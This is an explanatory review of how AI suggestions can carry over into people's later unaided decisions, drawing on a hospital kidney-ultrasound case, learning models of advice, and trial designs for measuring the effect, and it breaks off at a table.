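# How AI suggestions shape people's later decisions, and how to test for it

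## What it means for a later choice to copy an earlier suggestion

Many people now make decisions with an AI system that suggests an answer and leaves the choice to them. A person who has seen many of its suggestions may keep choosing as the system would have, on new cases and with the system switched off, even where it was wrong. Carry-over is a change in later choices, towards what the AI suggested earlier, that would not have happened without those suggestions. It is hard to establish because several other things produce the same behaviour.

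An example from The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto shows the difficulty. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner there, leads a clinic for hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine does not drain properly. Some cases resolve on their own and others need surgery. Clinicians monitor the children with repeated ultrasounds and may also order a diuretic renogram, a nuclear scan that exposes the child to radiation and can require a needle in a vein and a catheter in the urethra.

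Researchers at the hospital built a model that estimates from ultrasound images how likely an obstruction is. They tested it in a silent trial, in which a model runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its predictions. Rickard, who also helped to oversee the model, found that she could anticipate how it would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children she sent for the invasive scan fell from 80 to 58 per cent. Jethro Kwong and colleagues described the case in NEJM AI in 2024. The hospital's own account, SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, attributes her improvement directly to repeated exposure to the model.

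The team named the effect "induced belief revision" and described two forms of it. In model-induced belief revision, a clinician sees a model's inputs and outputs so often that she can anticipate its predictions on new cases. In data-induced belief revision, she develops an unconscious intuition from collecting and labelling the data, which needs no AI. As Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) explain in *The silent trial*, their project counted a kidney as obstructed if the child's chart showed that the child eventually had an operation. Anyone who assembles such records sees each ultrasound next to its outcome and can learn to read ultrasounds that way, so whatever Rickard learned from assembling them did not come from a suggestion.

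The version of the model she came to know also matters. In the first silent trial, from August to December 2020, the original model flagged every kidney as obstructed, largely because the new images were in a different file format from the training images. A clinician who copied that version would have ordered more scans. After the repair, the model separated obstructed from unobstructed kidneys well, so the fall in scans is consistent only with exposure to the repaired version.

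### Rival explanations

At least five explanations fit the fall from 80 to 58 per cent, and more than one could be true.

Random variation is the weakest of these explanations. Rickard sees up to 100 children a month, and even if each percentage came from only 100 children, a gap of 22 points would be about three and a half times its standard error. A general trend is much harder to dismiss, because the mix of patients can change. In the first silent trial, 45 of 150 children (30 per cent) had an obstruction by the project's definition, compared with 28 of 202 (14 per cent) in the second. Some of that drop may be only because the later children had had less time to reach an operation. But if the clinic was seeing milder cases, a clinician would have ordered fewer scans even if their judgement had not changed.

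Rickard may also have had the skill already. An experienced practitioner and a competent model will reach the same conclusion about most patients without either influencing the other, so her being able to predict the model is weak evidence that she learned from it. A person can also predict a model without adopting its judgement. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, a study of a model for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, experts worked through the model's predictions and reasons, then guessed its output on new cases. They were right 35 times and wrong 20 times, which shows that they partly understood the model but not whether they would now diagnose as it did. Existing skill alone cannot explain a change over three years, though. If Rickard already had the skill, something must have made her readier to act on it, and seeing the model's output match her own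 judgement could have done that.

Another possibility is that she gained skill from the model. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) gives experimental support for this in cancer diagnosis. Novices diagnosed 15 cases with an AI and then 15 without it. Their answers on the aided cases diverged from the AI's classification by an average of 0.138 when it was right and 0.756 when it was wrong, so they were not simply copying it. On the later, unaided cases, their calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) was slightly better than that of novices who had practised alone, by 0.027 (95 per cent interval 0.007 to 0.047). People who had rejected many of the AI's mistakes therefore still benefited from it after it was removed.

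Open persuasion would also produce fewer scans. The project existed partly to spare low-risk children the renogram, and Rickard herself made that case to the hospital's writers. Someone who accepts that argument will order fewer scans and know why.

The hospital team favours the remaining explanation, that she absorbed the model's way of sorting ultrasounds without noticing. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, also interpret the case as clinicians intuitively picking up the criteria behind the model's predictions. However, they refer to a group of clinicians, while SickKids describes one nurse practitioner.

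Each of these explanations would lead to a lower scan rate, so one case is not enough to tell them apart. An investigator would need to know what Rickard would have done if she had never encountered the model, and the closest substitute would be a comparable clinician who hadn't. The investigator would also need to look at the patients on whom the model was wrong, because when it is right, a clinician who copies it gives the same answer as one who has become better at her job. The scan rate combines all patients, so it doesn't show what happened in those cases or whether the change was good for patients, since fewer scans are an improvement only if the clinic still finds the obstructions.

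### Suggestion, following, carry-over and persuasion

A suggestion is an answer or option that an AI system offers while leaving the person free to choose. For example, a navigation app makes a suggestion when it highlights a route along the river, because the driver can ignore it, whereas a car that steers itself along the river does not.

Immediate following means taking the option the AI suggests for the decision at hand, as when the driver sees the river route and takes it. This is the easiest kind of influence to observe, and it can be strong even among specialists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which radiologists read an image, formed a view and then saw an AI recommendation that the experimenters had deliberately made wrong. In 61 of 180 such cases, the radiologists gave up a correct first impression for the AI's error. This result doesn't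 show what they would do the next day without the AI.

Carry-over occurs when an earlier suggestion changes a later choice. For example, a navigation app shows a driver a route along the river. The next day her phone is dead, and she takes that route, though she would have stayed on the main road had the app never shown it to her. If she would have taken the river route without the app's suggestion, because a neighbour had already told her about it or roadworks had closed the main road, the drive would not be carry-over. The drive can be carry-over even if she ignored the app every time it highlighted the river route and tried the route only later.

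Persuasion is a change in belief or choice caused by reasons, emphasis or authority offered in favour of an option. For example, the app adds that the river route saves six minutes, and this convinces the driver. Conversational AI systems give people many such reasons, since they usually explain their answers in fluent prose. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes a researcher who warns that these systems always aim to give a coherent response, which can be dangerous in medicine. A choice made weeks later may result from an argument the person still remembers and accepts. The definition of carry-over rules out chance, general trends and existing skill, but it doesn't specify how the earlier suggestions influenced the later choice, so an investigator has to establish that separately.

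### Implicit learning

Implicit learning changes people's behaviour without them intending it or being able to report what they learned. In the standard example, most people can form correct sentences in their first language, and notice incorrect ones, without being able to state the rules.

The psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the term in 1967 with an experiment designed to reproduce this kind of learning in the laboratory. He composed strings of letters from an artificial grammar, which can be drawn as points joined by lettered arrows. Every path from the entrance to the exit spells a permitted string. Such a grammar might allow VXVS and TPTXVS but not TPTPS. Participants memorised permitted strings, believing that they were taking a memory test. Afterwards they learned that the strings followed rules, but not what the rules were, and had to judge whether new strings obeyed them.

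Reber's participants classified the new strings better than chance but could not explain the rules, so Reber concluded that they had learned the grammar implicitly. In experiments of this design, people typically classify about 65 per cent of the new strings correctly, where guessing would give about 50.

Other psychologists accepted Reber's result but disputed his conclusion. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, gave some participants whole strings to study and others only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. The two groups judged new strings about equally well. People in Reber's experiment may therefore have consciously known that certain pairs looked familiar, which would have been enough to do the task, and may have been unable to state the grammar because they had never learned it. *Concurrent visual sequence learning*, a more recent paper, still calls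 Reber's inference debatable.

Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues point out in *Implicit Learning* that a claim of implicit learning depends on proving that the learner was unaware, and an experimenter may always have failed to ask the right question. Some of the better evidence came from patients with severe amnesia, who learned artificial grammars normally although they could form few new conscious memories. This makes it likely that the brain can learn regularities without awareness, but to show that a particular person did so on a particular task, researchers need explicit criteria for unawareness.

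Rickard's case does not meet any such criterion. She had noticed that she could predict the model, although the hospital team describes an unconscious intuition. She may not have noticed which features of the image she was using, or that her own decisions had begun to change.

### Two uses of the word "implicit"

Research on AI suggestions also uses "implicit" to describe a suggestion's delayed effect on later choices, whether or not the person is aware of it. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play a game with six slot machines whose payouts they had to learn by trial. On each of 30 turns, a player named a machine, saw which one a software "robot" would pick, and then made a final choice. Players switched to the robot's pick on only about 4 per cent of turns, roughly once a game, but the robots still affected which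 machines players named first on later turns. Pandya and colleagues called the switching "explicit influence" and the delayed effect "implicit influence".

The study's finding is about when the influence occurs. A player might think "the robot keeps choosing the fourth machine, so I'll try it next time", and the influence would be delayed but fully conscious. The experiment did not test awareness. The closest measure was a set of ratings after the game, in which players said how far they agreed that they had followed each robot's advice. They gave their highest rating to the robot with which they also performed best, which gives little reason to think they were unaware of its influence. Anyone who cites the study as evidence that AI changes people unconsciously is confusing delayed influence with unconscious influence. In what follows, "implicit" means without awareness, and "delayed" describes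 influence that appears later.

### Why carry-over matters

Laws and hospital procedures rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes. As Vicente and Matute note, the European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of AI in areas where errors could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. A supervisor catches an error only if she judges the case differently from the AI. If months of work with the system have taught her to make the same error, she will approve it in good faith, and having her work without the AI will not make her judgement independent again.

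Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated diagnostic task repeated its errors when they later worked without it. Glickman and Sharot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people became more biased through repeated interaction with biased systems. Contrary evidence does not reliably correct a mistaken view that an AI has supplied. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Physicians then saw patients recover at the same rate regardless of classification, yet most still judged the treatment more effective for the "sensitive" ones. This happened even in an experiment where the treatment had no effect on anyone.

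Carry-over can also distort the tests meant to show whether a model is safe to use. The SickKids project checked its model's predictions against whether a child went on to have surgery, which is itself a clinical decision. If the clinicians involved have started to make decisions that match the model's predictions, the model could look more accurate than it is. A silent trial should prevent this by hiding the predictions from clinicians, but Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes a 2026 review that found huge variation in how researchers run such trials. The SickKids team recommends limiting a clinician's chances of being influenced by a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the care.

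## How an earlier suggestion can change a later choice

A suggestion can affect a choice made after it has disappeared only if it has changed the person in some lasting way. The person may have acquired a preference for an option, a rule for sorting cases, a new threshold for giving a certain answer, a working routine or a memory. Each of these leads to different behaviour once the AI is switched off, so an investigator can test for them separately.

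The most precise accounts come from research on reinforcement learning, which means learning through success and failure which option to choose. Most of the experiments studied the influence of human advisers, people whose choices participants could watch, or instructions from an experimenter. Applying their formulas to AI is an extrapolation, since people may respond differently to software than to another person.

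### A bias that lasts only while the suggestion is visible

The simplest possibility is that the person retains nothing from the suggestion. An option draws attention or looks like the safe choice only while it is highlighted. With the AI off, the person chooses as if they had never seen it. In *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* (2024), an artificial teacher gave advice on some turns of a card game. The best-fitting model included a fixed bonus for the advised card, and it also assumed that players learned from outcomes whether the advice was worth taking. A bonus that applies only when advice appears makes people more likely to follow that advice but does not affect later choices made without advice.

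Decision biasing lasts slightly longer. As Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, define it, seeing someone choose an option makes the observer more likely to choose it next time, but doesn't change how good the observer thinks it is. In its basic form:

π(d) becomes π(d) + α × (1 − π(d))

Here π(d) is the probability of choosing the demonstrated option d, and α is the strength of the influence, between 0 and 1. If π(d) is 50 per cent and α is 0.2, π(d) rises to 60 per cent for the next choice and then returns to 50 per cent.

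If suggestions still influenced people's second and later unaided choices, that would be evidence against decision biasing. In the slot-machine experiment by Pandya and colleagues, the robots affected which machine the players named before seeing the robot's new pick, which is evidence against a bias that needs a visible suggestion. However, the players had seen the robot's previous pick only one turn earlier, so decision biasing could explain some of that effect.

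### A raised value for the suggested option

In value shaping, a demonstration changes the observer's estimate of how good the option is. Najar and colleagues write this as:

Q(d) becomes Q(d) + α × (1 − Q(d))

Q(d) is the value the observer assigns to option d. The observer treats the other person's choice as if it had been a success of their own. A second formula turns values into choices:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (Q(A) − Q(B))))

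The choice sensitivity β determines how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. At zero, the person chooses at random.

Suppose options A and B both start with a value of 0.5 and an AI suggests A three times. With α at 0.2, the value of A rises to 0.6, then 0.68, then 0.744, while B stays at 0.5. With a choice sensitivity of 5, the person will later choose A about 77 per cent of the time, even if they followed none of the three suggestions. If the bias acted only while the advice was visible, they would later choose A 50 per cent of the time.

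Najar and colleagues compared the two processes in games where participants chose between abstract symbols that won or lost points. Between their own turns, participants saw which symbol another player had picked, but not whether it had won. In the first two experiments, with 24 and 44 participants, a computer secretly generated the other player's choices. A skilled player picked the better symbol 80 per cent of the time and an unskilled one 20 per cent.

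The researchers fitted four models to each participant's choices: decision biasing, value shaping, a model in which the observer works out the demonstrator's preferences, and a baseline in which the demonstrator has no influence. They penalised models for extra parameters and estimated what share of people each model described best. They also simulated choices from each model and checked that the method could identify which model had produced them. With a skilled demonstrator, value shaping best described an estimated 90 per cent of participants in the first experiment and all of them in the second. In a third dataset of 302 people, it best described 53 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

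A more direct test used runs of consecutive unaided turns. Decision biasing predicts that a demonstration will affect the second unaided choice less than the first. The researchers observed a lasting influence, which value shaping could reproduce but neither of the two versions of decision biasing they simulated could.

Participants had to select the demonstrated symbol themselves before they could continue, so part of the increase in its value may have come from making the choice rather than seeing it. With an unskilled demonstrator, the baseline fitted best, which suggests that people largely stopped imitating. Najar and colleagues' explanation is that α rises when the demonstrator picks the option the observer already prefers and falls otherwise. Their formula tracks agreement separately for each pair of symbols, so it doesn't settle whether an AI that is right about easy cases becomes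 more influential on hard ones.

The best-fitting version of value shaping also lowers the value of the option the demonstrator did not choose. In the illustration, B's value would fall from 0.5 to 0.256, and the person would choose A about 92 per cent of the time.

### Advice that changes how people learn from outcomes

Value shaping acts when the suggestion appears. Advice could instead change how people judge the results of their choices afterwards. Biele, Rieskamp and Gonzalez (2009), in *Computational models for the combination of advice and individual learning*, gave some participants good or bad advice before a long series of choices among several options. They compared five models that combined advice with experience, one of them Bayesian, against one that used experience alone. The best model adds a bonus to every outcome of the recommended option:

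Q(A) becomes Q(A) + α × (r + b − Q(A))

Here r is the reward the person receives and b is the bonus, which is zero for options nobody recommended. A success with the recommended option A feels better than the same success with B, and a failure feels less bad. The model correctly predicted that people would first follow the advice, then explore and finally return to the recommended option.

*The Neural Basis of Following Advice* (Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison with 21 people in a brain scanner. Each participant chose 168 times from four decks of cards, two identical good ones and two identical bad ones. Before starting, they had each received one recommendation, on a form filled in by someone who had already played. They chose the recommended deck 41.5 per cent of the time and the identical deck 21.5 per cent, and the preference lasted throughout the experiment.

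A model in which advice only raises the starting value of a deck could not explain this persistence, because experience with the cards gradually corrects the starting value. The researchers compared models by how well they predicted individual choices, using two different penalties for complexity. The outcome bonus alone scored about the same as a combination of bonus and higher starting value under one penalty, but the combination scored better under the other. Removing the bonus worsened the fit more than removing the higher starting value did. But participants knew that the adviser had experience and that the adviser's pay depended partly on theirs, so some may have been persuaded by the recommendation and simply remembered and trusted it.

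False instructions can have a similar effect. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) falsely told participants that a particular symbol had the highest or lowest chance of a reward. Participants' choices continued to reflect the instruction despite their experience. The researchers simulated two possible brain circuits, one in which the instruction distorts what the reward system learns, and another in which the reward system learns the true odds but the instruction overrides it at the moment of choice. Both reproduced the main behaviour, so the researchers also fitted simpler learning models and Bayesian models to the choices. The best-fitting model included a confirmation bias, in which people give more weight to outcomes that agree with the instruction and less to those that contradict it.

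Such a bias can make a recommended option seem much better than it is. If someone gives its successes twice the normal weight and its failures half, an option that succeeds 30 per cent of the time will come to seem as if it succeeds 63 per cent of the time.

A later experiment supports the override account. Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, told people once that a poor symbol was the best. The 103 people in the final analysis then made 240 training choices with feedback, followed by 90 without. In the choices without feedback, they preferred that symbol to an equally poor one by odds of nearly five to one. In the model that best fit both phases, people learn the symbol's value accurately but add a fixed amount to it whenever they make a choice. The evidence for this model was strong in the last phase but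 weaker during training, where a Bayesian alternative remained plausible. Advice given once can therefore keep biasing a person's choices, if the person remembers it.

The table extends the earlier illustration to these models. Both options now succeed half the time, and the person learns from their own outcomes at a rate of 0.2. Each figure is the percentage of choices that would go to A, calculated from A's average value.

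| Lasting effect of the suggestions | Before A has been tried | After five tries of A | After many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Value of A raised to 0.744 | 77 | 60 | 50 |
| Bonus of 0.1 on each outcome of A | 50 | 58 | 62 |
| Successes of A count double, failures half | 50 | 76 | 82 |
| Fixed addition of 0.244 whenever choosing | 77 | 77 | 77 |

A single unaided choice cannot distinguish a raised value from a fixed addition, because both give 77 per cent. Later outcomes can distinguish them, because experience corrects a raised value but not a fixed addition. Najar and colleagues call value shaping, which raises the value, equivalent to a bonus on outcomes, and the two are hard to tell apart while demonstrations continue. Once demonstrations stop, the raised value fades with experience, but the outcome bonus continues to favour A. A preference that persisted through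 many outcomes would therefore count against value shaping. However, even a raised value could last a long time where people rarely learn whether they were right.

### Treating suggestions as evidence

Someone could also use a suggestion as evidence about the case, by Bayes' rule. The updated probability that an answer is correct depends on how likely the person thought it was beforehand and how often the AI suggests it when it is right and when it is wrong:

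new probability = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the earlier probability that the answer is correct, h is how often the AI suggests the answer when it is correct, and f is how often the AI suggests the answer when it is wrong.

A Bayesian would remember a conclusion about the case and an estimate of the AI's reliability. The conclusion would still affect their later decisions about the same case once the AI was gone, but they would have no reason to lean towards the AI's answer in a new, unrelated case. If a system gives the same answer to the same question three times, a Bayesian who knows this counts it once, while in value shaping each repetition raises the value further. An effect that grows with mere repetition would therefore be evidence against Bayesian updating.

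*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations. "DGP" means "data-generating process", which here is whatever produces the recommendations. In each of 160 rounds, 377 people saw a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then indicated whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and participants could change their estimate. The AI judged 76 per cent of the faces correctly. Participants judged 62 per cent correctly before its recommendation and 66 per cent after.

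The AI said "over 21" for about 83 per cent of the people who were over 21 and 30 per cent of those who were not. If its mistakes are unrelated to the participant's own impression, then under Bayes' rule, a 50 per cent estimate that someone is over 21 should rise to 73 per cent, and a 2.5 per cent estimate to only about 7. Participants did nearly the opposite. When the AI contradicted a very confident estimate of under 21, the average rose from 2.5 to 32 per cent, but estimates just below 50 rose by only about 8 points. Participants left their estimates unchanged in 79 per cent of all cases. The half who had received the AI's accuracy figures revised their estimates in much the same way as the others.

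The researchers compared how well three models predicted data not used to fit them. In the aggregate data, a flexible version of Bayes' rule did worse than two non-Bayesian models. In one of these, people ignore a recommendation that agrees with them and otherwise move part of the way towards 50 per cent. The researchers estimated that people move a little over halfway to 50 per cent, which would take someone from 2.5 to about 29 per cent.

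Each round also began with an unaided judgement of a new face, so the experiment offers some evidence on carry-over. The AI was more accurate than 98 per cent of the participants were on their own, so anyone who had learned to judge age as it did should have improved. But Kovach and colleagues found no linear trend in the accuracy of the initial estimates (p = 0.192) and no visible change in how people revised them. This makes a large, general effect within a 40-minute session unlikely. A smaller effect is still possible, because people's estimates could have moved closer to the AI's without becoming more accurate. Every participant also saw the AI's recommendations, so there was no control group to show whether fatigue had offset any improvement.

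### A wrong rule for classifying cases

The advice experiments repeatedly used the same few options. But a clinician sees a new patient each time, so a preference for one particular option explains little about her later choices. She could instead learn from an AI to link a feature of the cases to an answer.

Suppose an AI wrongly classifies every kidney ultrasound from an older, grainier scanner as obstructed. Someone who works with it may start to see graininess as a sign of obstruction. The learning formulas can describe this if they assign values to features instead of options. Each suggestion of "obstructed" then strengthens the link between that label and the image's features. The advice studies did not test this extension.

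After the AI is removed, the person would misread grainy images, including ones the AI never classified, and judge sharp ones as before. Errors that appeared equally often in sharp images, or only in images the AI had classified, would be evidence against a learned rule. Vicente and Matute found that people repeated a biased AI's errors when working alone, as they would if they had learned such a rule. This is compatible with the experiment on faces, where accuracy didn't change, because people can learn a simple, consistent mistake more easily than a neural network's complicated way of estimating age.

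If the AI's rule is correct, people who learn it become more skilled, as the novices in *Tool and Trainer?* may have.

### A shifted response criterion

A person's answers can also change even if they perceive the cases the same way. Imagine a clinician who privately rates her suspicion of an obstruction from 0 to 100 and orders a scan at 60 or above. After months of working with an AI that readily recommends scans, she orders them at 50 or above. She still ranks the patients in the same order, but those she rates between 50 and 60 now get a scan.

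She keeps using the lower threshold after the AI is switched off. It may have dropped because she came to think that obstructions are common, or because ordering a scan began to feel normal. If only her threshold has changed, her extra scans will be for borderline patients of every type, whereas a wrong rule would concentrate them among patients with a particular feature. If she ranked patients in a different order, or ordered extra scans for patients she had rated as low-risk, that would count against a pure threshold shift. Measuring her threshold separately from her ability to tell which patients have an obstruction requires cases with known answers.

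In a choice between two fixed options, a criterion shift is mathematically the same as adding a fixed amount to one option's value. A shift of 0.244 in favour of A would again give 77 per cent. The two differ only when the cases vary and the person has something to inspect.

### A habit of not inspecting the case

People who receive an answer from an AI with every case may stop examining the cases closely. They are then left with a routine for how long to look, what to check and when to stop, which need not include any preference for the AI's answers.

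After the AI is removed, the person may still glance at an image for three seconds when it needs thirty. They will make more mistakes, but not necessarily ones that resemble the AI's. The habit counts as carry-over only if it moves their choices towards what the AI suggested. This could happen if a quick look reveals only the feature that also misled the AI. Otherwise, the habit is closer to a loss of skill or effort.

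An investigator could require the exposed group to examine every case fully before answering. If they still repeated the AI's errors, the habit could not be the whole explanation. During the aided phase, Kovach and colleagues had participants give their own estimate before seeing the recommendation, which left less opportunity for such a habit than showing the AI's answer first.

### Mistaking the AI's idea for one's own

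People often remember information after forgetting where they learned it. Source confusion occurs when they attribute it to the wrong source. A driver may remember that the river route is the sensible one and believe she worked this out herself, when her navigation app suggested it. The same can happen with reasons, as when an analyst reuses an AI agent's argument believing it is her own. This makes the effect of source confusion on later choices hard to separate from persuasion.

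Switching off an AI doesn't remove the ideas it has suggested, and the user may then have nothing left to remind her where they came from. If she later learns that the AI was unreliable, she can discount the suggestions she remembers as the AI's, but she has no reason to discount an idea she believes was her own. Telling people that the AI was unreliable should therefore help less as time passes and they forget which ideas came from it.

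If people correctly say that an idea came from the AI and choose it anyway, source confusion doesn't explain the choice. It also doesn't easily explain errors on new cases, where the person has no earlier answer to remember, unless she mistook a general rule from the AI for her own. If someone says the AI's suggestion was her own idea, that doesn't prove source confusion, since she may have had the same idea before the AI suggested it.

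## Defining the effect: compared with whom, and after how long

Nobody can observe what a person who has seen an AI's suggestions would have chosen without them, so measuring carry-over requires a substitute for that unobserved choice. The choice of substitute and the time of measurement both affect how large the carry-over appears, and sometimes whether any appears.

### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

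The easiest substitute is the same person before they had the AI. The fall in Rickard's scan rate is such a comparison. But people also change without AI. They improve with practice, get tired, forget things and find out how earlier cases ended. Their circumstances change too, as when a shortage of resources forces them to decide differently.

For example, suppose a clinician works with an AI from January to June. Before and after that period, she works alone while the hospital records what the AI would have suggested for each case, without showing her. She agrees with 60 per cent of these hidden suggestions before and 74 per cent after, a rise of 14 points. Comparable colleagues who never saw a suggestion also started at 60 per cent but rose to 66 through practice alone, so only 8 of her 14 points can be carry-over. Comparing her only with her earlier self can also hide an effect. If harder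 cases had lowered her colleagues' agreement to 52 per cent while hers stayed at 60, she would seem unaffected although the AI had raised her agreement by 8 points.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) therefore argues that the comparison should be with another history that also develops over time, not with a fixed starting point. In the example, the clinicians who saw the suggestions are the exposed group, and their colleagues who did not are the control group, which provides that other history.

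### Four effects of assistance

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four such comparisons for trials in which the same people make many decisions. Each compares outcomes of the decision at time t, according to whether the person had the AI's help on earlier decisions and whether they have it on this one. Below, 0 stands for a decision without the AI and 1 for a decision with it, so Y(0…0, 1) is the outcome at time t for someone who made all earlier decisions alone and now has the AI for the first time. The percentages are invented.

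| History | Earlier decisions | Decision at time t | Outcome | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never assisted | Alone | Alone | Y(0…0, 0) | 70% |
| Assisted for the first time | Alone | With AI | Y(0…0, 1) | 78% |
| Always assisted | With AI | With AI | Y(1…1, 1) | 82% |
| Assistance withdrawn | With AI | Alone | Y(1…1, 0) | 66% |

Each effect is the difference between two of these outcomes, averaged over all the decision-makers:

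global effect = Y(1…1, 1) − Y(0…0, 0) = 82 − 70 = +12 points

immediate effect = Y(0…0, 1) − Y(0…0, 0) = 78 − 70 = +8 points

habituation effect = Y(1…1, 1) − Y(0…0, 1) = 82 − 78 = +4 points

skilling effect = Y(1…1, 0) − Y(0…0, 0) = 66 − 70 = −4 points

The global effect is what a hospital would gain by using the AI for every decision instead of none. It always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because the outcome of first-time assistance, 78, cancels out: (78 − 70) + (82 − 78) = 82 − 70.

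Both sides of each comparison refer to the same point in time, so general trends affect them equally. Separating the immediate and habituation effects also helps to explain why a tool's benefit changes during a trial. At the first decision nobody has been exposed before, so the habituation effect is zero and the global effect equals the immediate effect. If that was +5 points at the start and the figures above apply later, the global effect has grown by 7 points. Repeated exposure accounts for 4 of these points. The other 3 come from the rise in the immediate effect from 5 to 8, which reflects changes in the people, cases or setting that would have happened without exposure.

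A negative immediate effect with a positive habituation effect suggests that people need time to learn to use the tool, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend training them before they use it on real cases. A positive immediate effect with a negative habituation effect means that an early benefit is fading, perhaps because people have begun to accept all of the AI's suggestions or to ignore them. Both produce the same pattern of effects, so the researchers suggest interviewing participants to find out which has happened.

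The skilling effect doesn't follow from the other three. A trial that measured people only while they had the AI would show a 12-point benefit, but not that they now do worse alone than if they had never used it. An investigator also can't measure the skilling effect by switching the AI off and seeing how far performance falls. In the example, accuracy falls by 16 points, from 82 to 66 per cent, but 12 of those points come from losing the AI's help and only 4 from a change in the clinicians themselves. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that someone who does worse without a useful tool has not necessarily been harmed by using it.

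### From correct answers to the AI's answers

The skilling effect is the closest of the four to carry-over, because it compares people who have lost the AI with people who never had it. But it measures whether decisions are correct, while carry-over concerns whether they have moved towards what the AI suggested. The remedy is to keep the comparison and change the outcome. Let Q be 1 when a person's decision matches the hidden suggestion and 0 when it does not. Then:

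carry-over at time t = average of Q(1…1, 0) − Q(0…0, 0)

Wang and Baiocchi define the same measure of agreement but use it to study the decisions where people defer to a visible recommendation.

The change matters because the same loss of accuracy can have different causes. If an AI answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 20 wrong, anyone else who gets one of those 20 wrong has given the same answer as the AI.

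| Group, working alone | Correct where the AI is right (of 80) | Correct where the AI is wrong (of 20) | Total correct | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never assisted | 58 | 12 | 70 | 66 |
| Assistance withdrawn, version A | 60 | 6 | 66 | 74 |
| Assistance withdrawn, version B | 55 | 11 | 66 | 64 |

In both versions the skilling effect is −4 points. In version A, agreement with the AI has risen by 8 points, and the extra errors are in cases where the AI was wrong. In version B, agreement has fallen by 2 points, so the exposed group has become less accurate without moving towards the AI, perhaps through lack of practice. The control group's 66 per cent is the level of agreement that would have occurred anyway. A rise above that level could still come from better judgement rather than copying.

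The comparison isolates the effect of the suggestions only if the control group gets the same practice on the same kinds of case. If the exposed group learns the correct answer after each case, the control group should too. The AI also has to stay the same. Rickard's hospital repaired its model between silent trials, so "what the model would have suggested" could refer to either version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the same model version throughout a study. It also warns that control participants may use an AI without permission, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

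### When one person supplies both sides of the comparison

Randomising cases instead of people can save effort. Each person decides some cases with the AI and others without it, and so acts as their own control. Differences in ability between people no longer affect the comparison, and a trial can run with very few participants.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with a single judge. The judge decided whether arrested people should be released before trial, and saw a computed risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, only in even-numbered cases. The analysis assumed there was no spillover, meaning that showing the score in one case did not affect the decision in another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) questions this assumption. People try to be consistent, so a judge who sees scores in half the cases may infer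 a pattern from them and apply it to the rest, or may ignore the scores altogether.

Raji and Liu mainly model how exposure changes a judge's response to visible scores. In one version, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation that conflicts with their own view is:

responsiveness = b + a × (share of earlier cases with a score)

Here b is the judge's responsiveness before any exposure, and a is how much full exposure would add to it. Suppose both are 0.4, and following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 points. If two identical judges each see scores in half their cases, their responsiveness settles at 0.6 and the measured effect is 12 points. If instead one judge sees scores in every case and the other in none, the first judge's responsiveness is 0.8 and the measured effect is 16 points. A court would need to know the second figure before adopting the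 score for all cases.

Randomising by case can also overestimate the effect. This happens in another version, where judges have a limited capacity to act on "high risk" warnings and respond less as these accumulate. Raji and Liu also simulated several judges using the Dane County data. Changing how the scores were distributed among the judges altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The judges' responses were simulated, so this shows how much the result depends on the assumption, not how large the error was in the real trial.

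In these models, a judge's decisions in cases without a score stay the same. Carry-over creates a worse problem because it changes the decisions that serve as the control. Suppose the clinicians in version A, who agree with the AI on 74 per cent of cases when working alone, agree on 86 per cent when they see its suggestions. A case-by-case trial would compare these two figures and find an effect of 12 points. But people who were never exposed to the suggestions agree on 66 per cent of cases, and compared with them the effect is 20 points. The 8-point difference is the carry-over, which can't be estimated from these clinicians alone without further assumptions.

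Kosuke Imai and colleagues, who analysed the Dane County trial, tested for spillover and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected the kind they describe. The test rearranges which cases had scores while keeping the overall proportion the same, so it can detect an effect that depends on the order of the cases. But a judge's average exposure to scores soon settles at about one half whatever the order, so its influence is then the same in every arrangement. Imai's team also acknowledged that the test might have had too little statistical power.

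### Staggered starts and stops

The alternative is to randomise people, so that each one follows an assigned schedule. Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, participants begin the treatment at different times. The double version also has participants who begin with the treatment and stop at different times, along with some who always have it and some who never do. With four decision points, there are eight schedules:

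| Schedule | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 |
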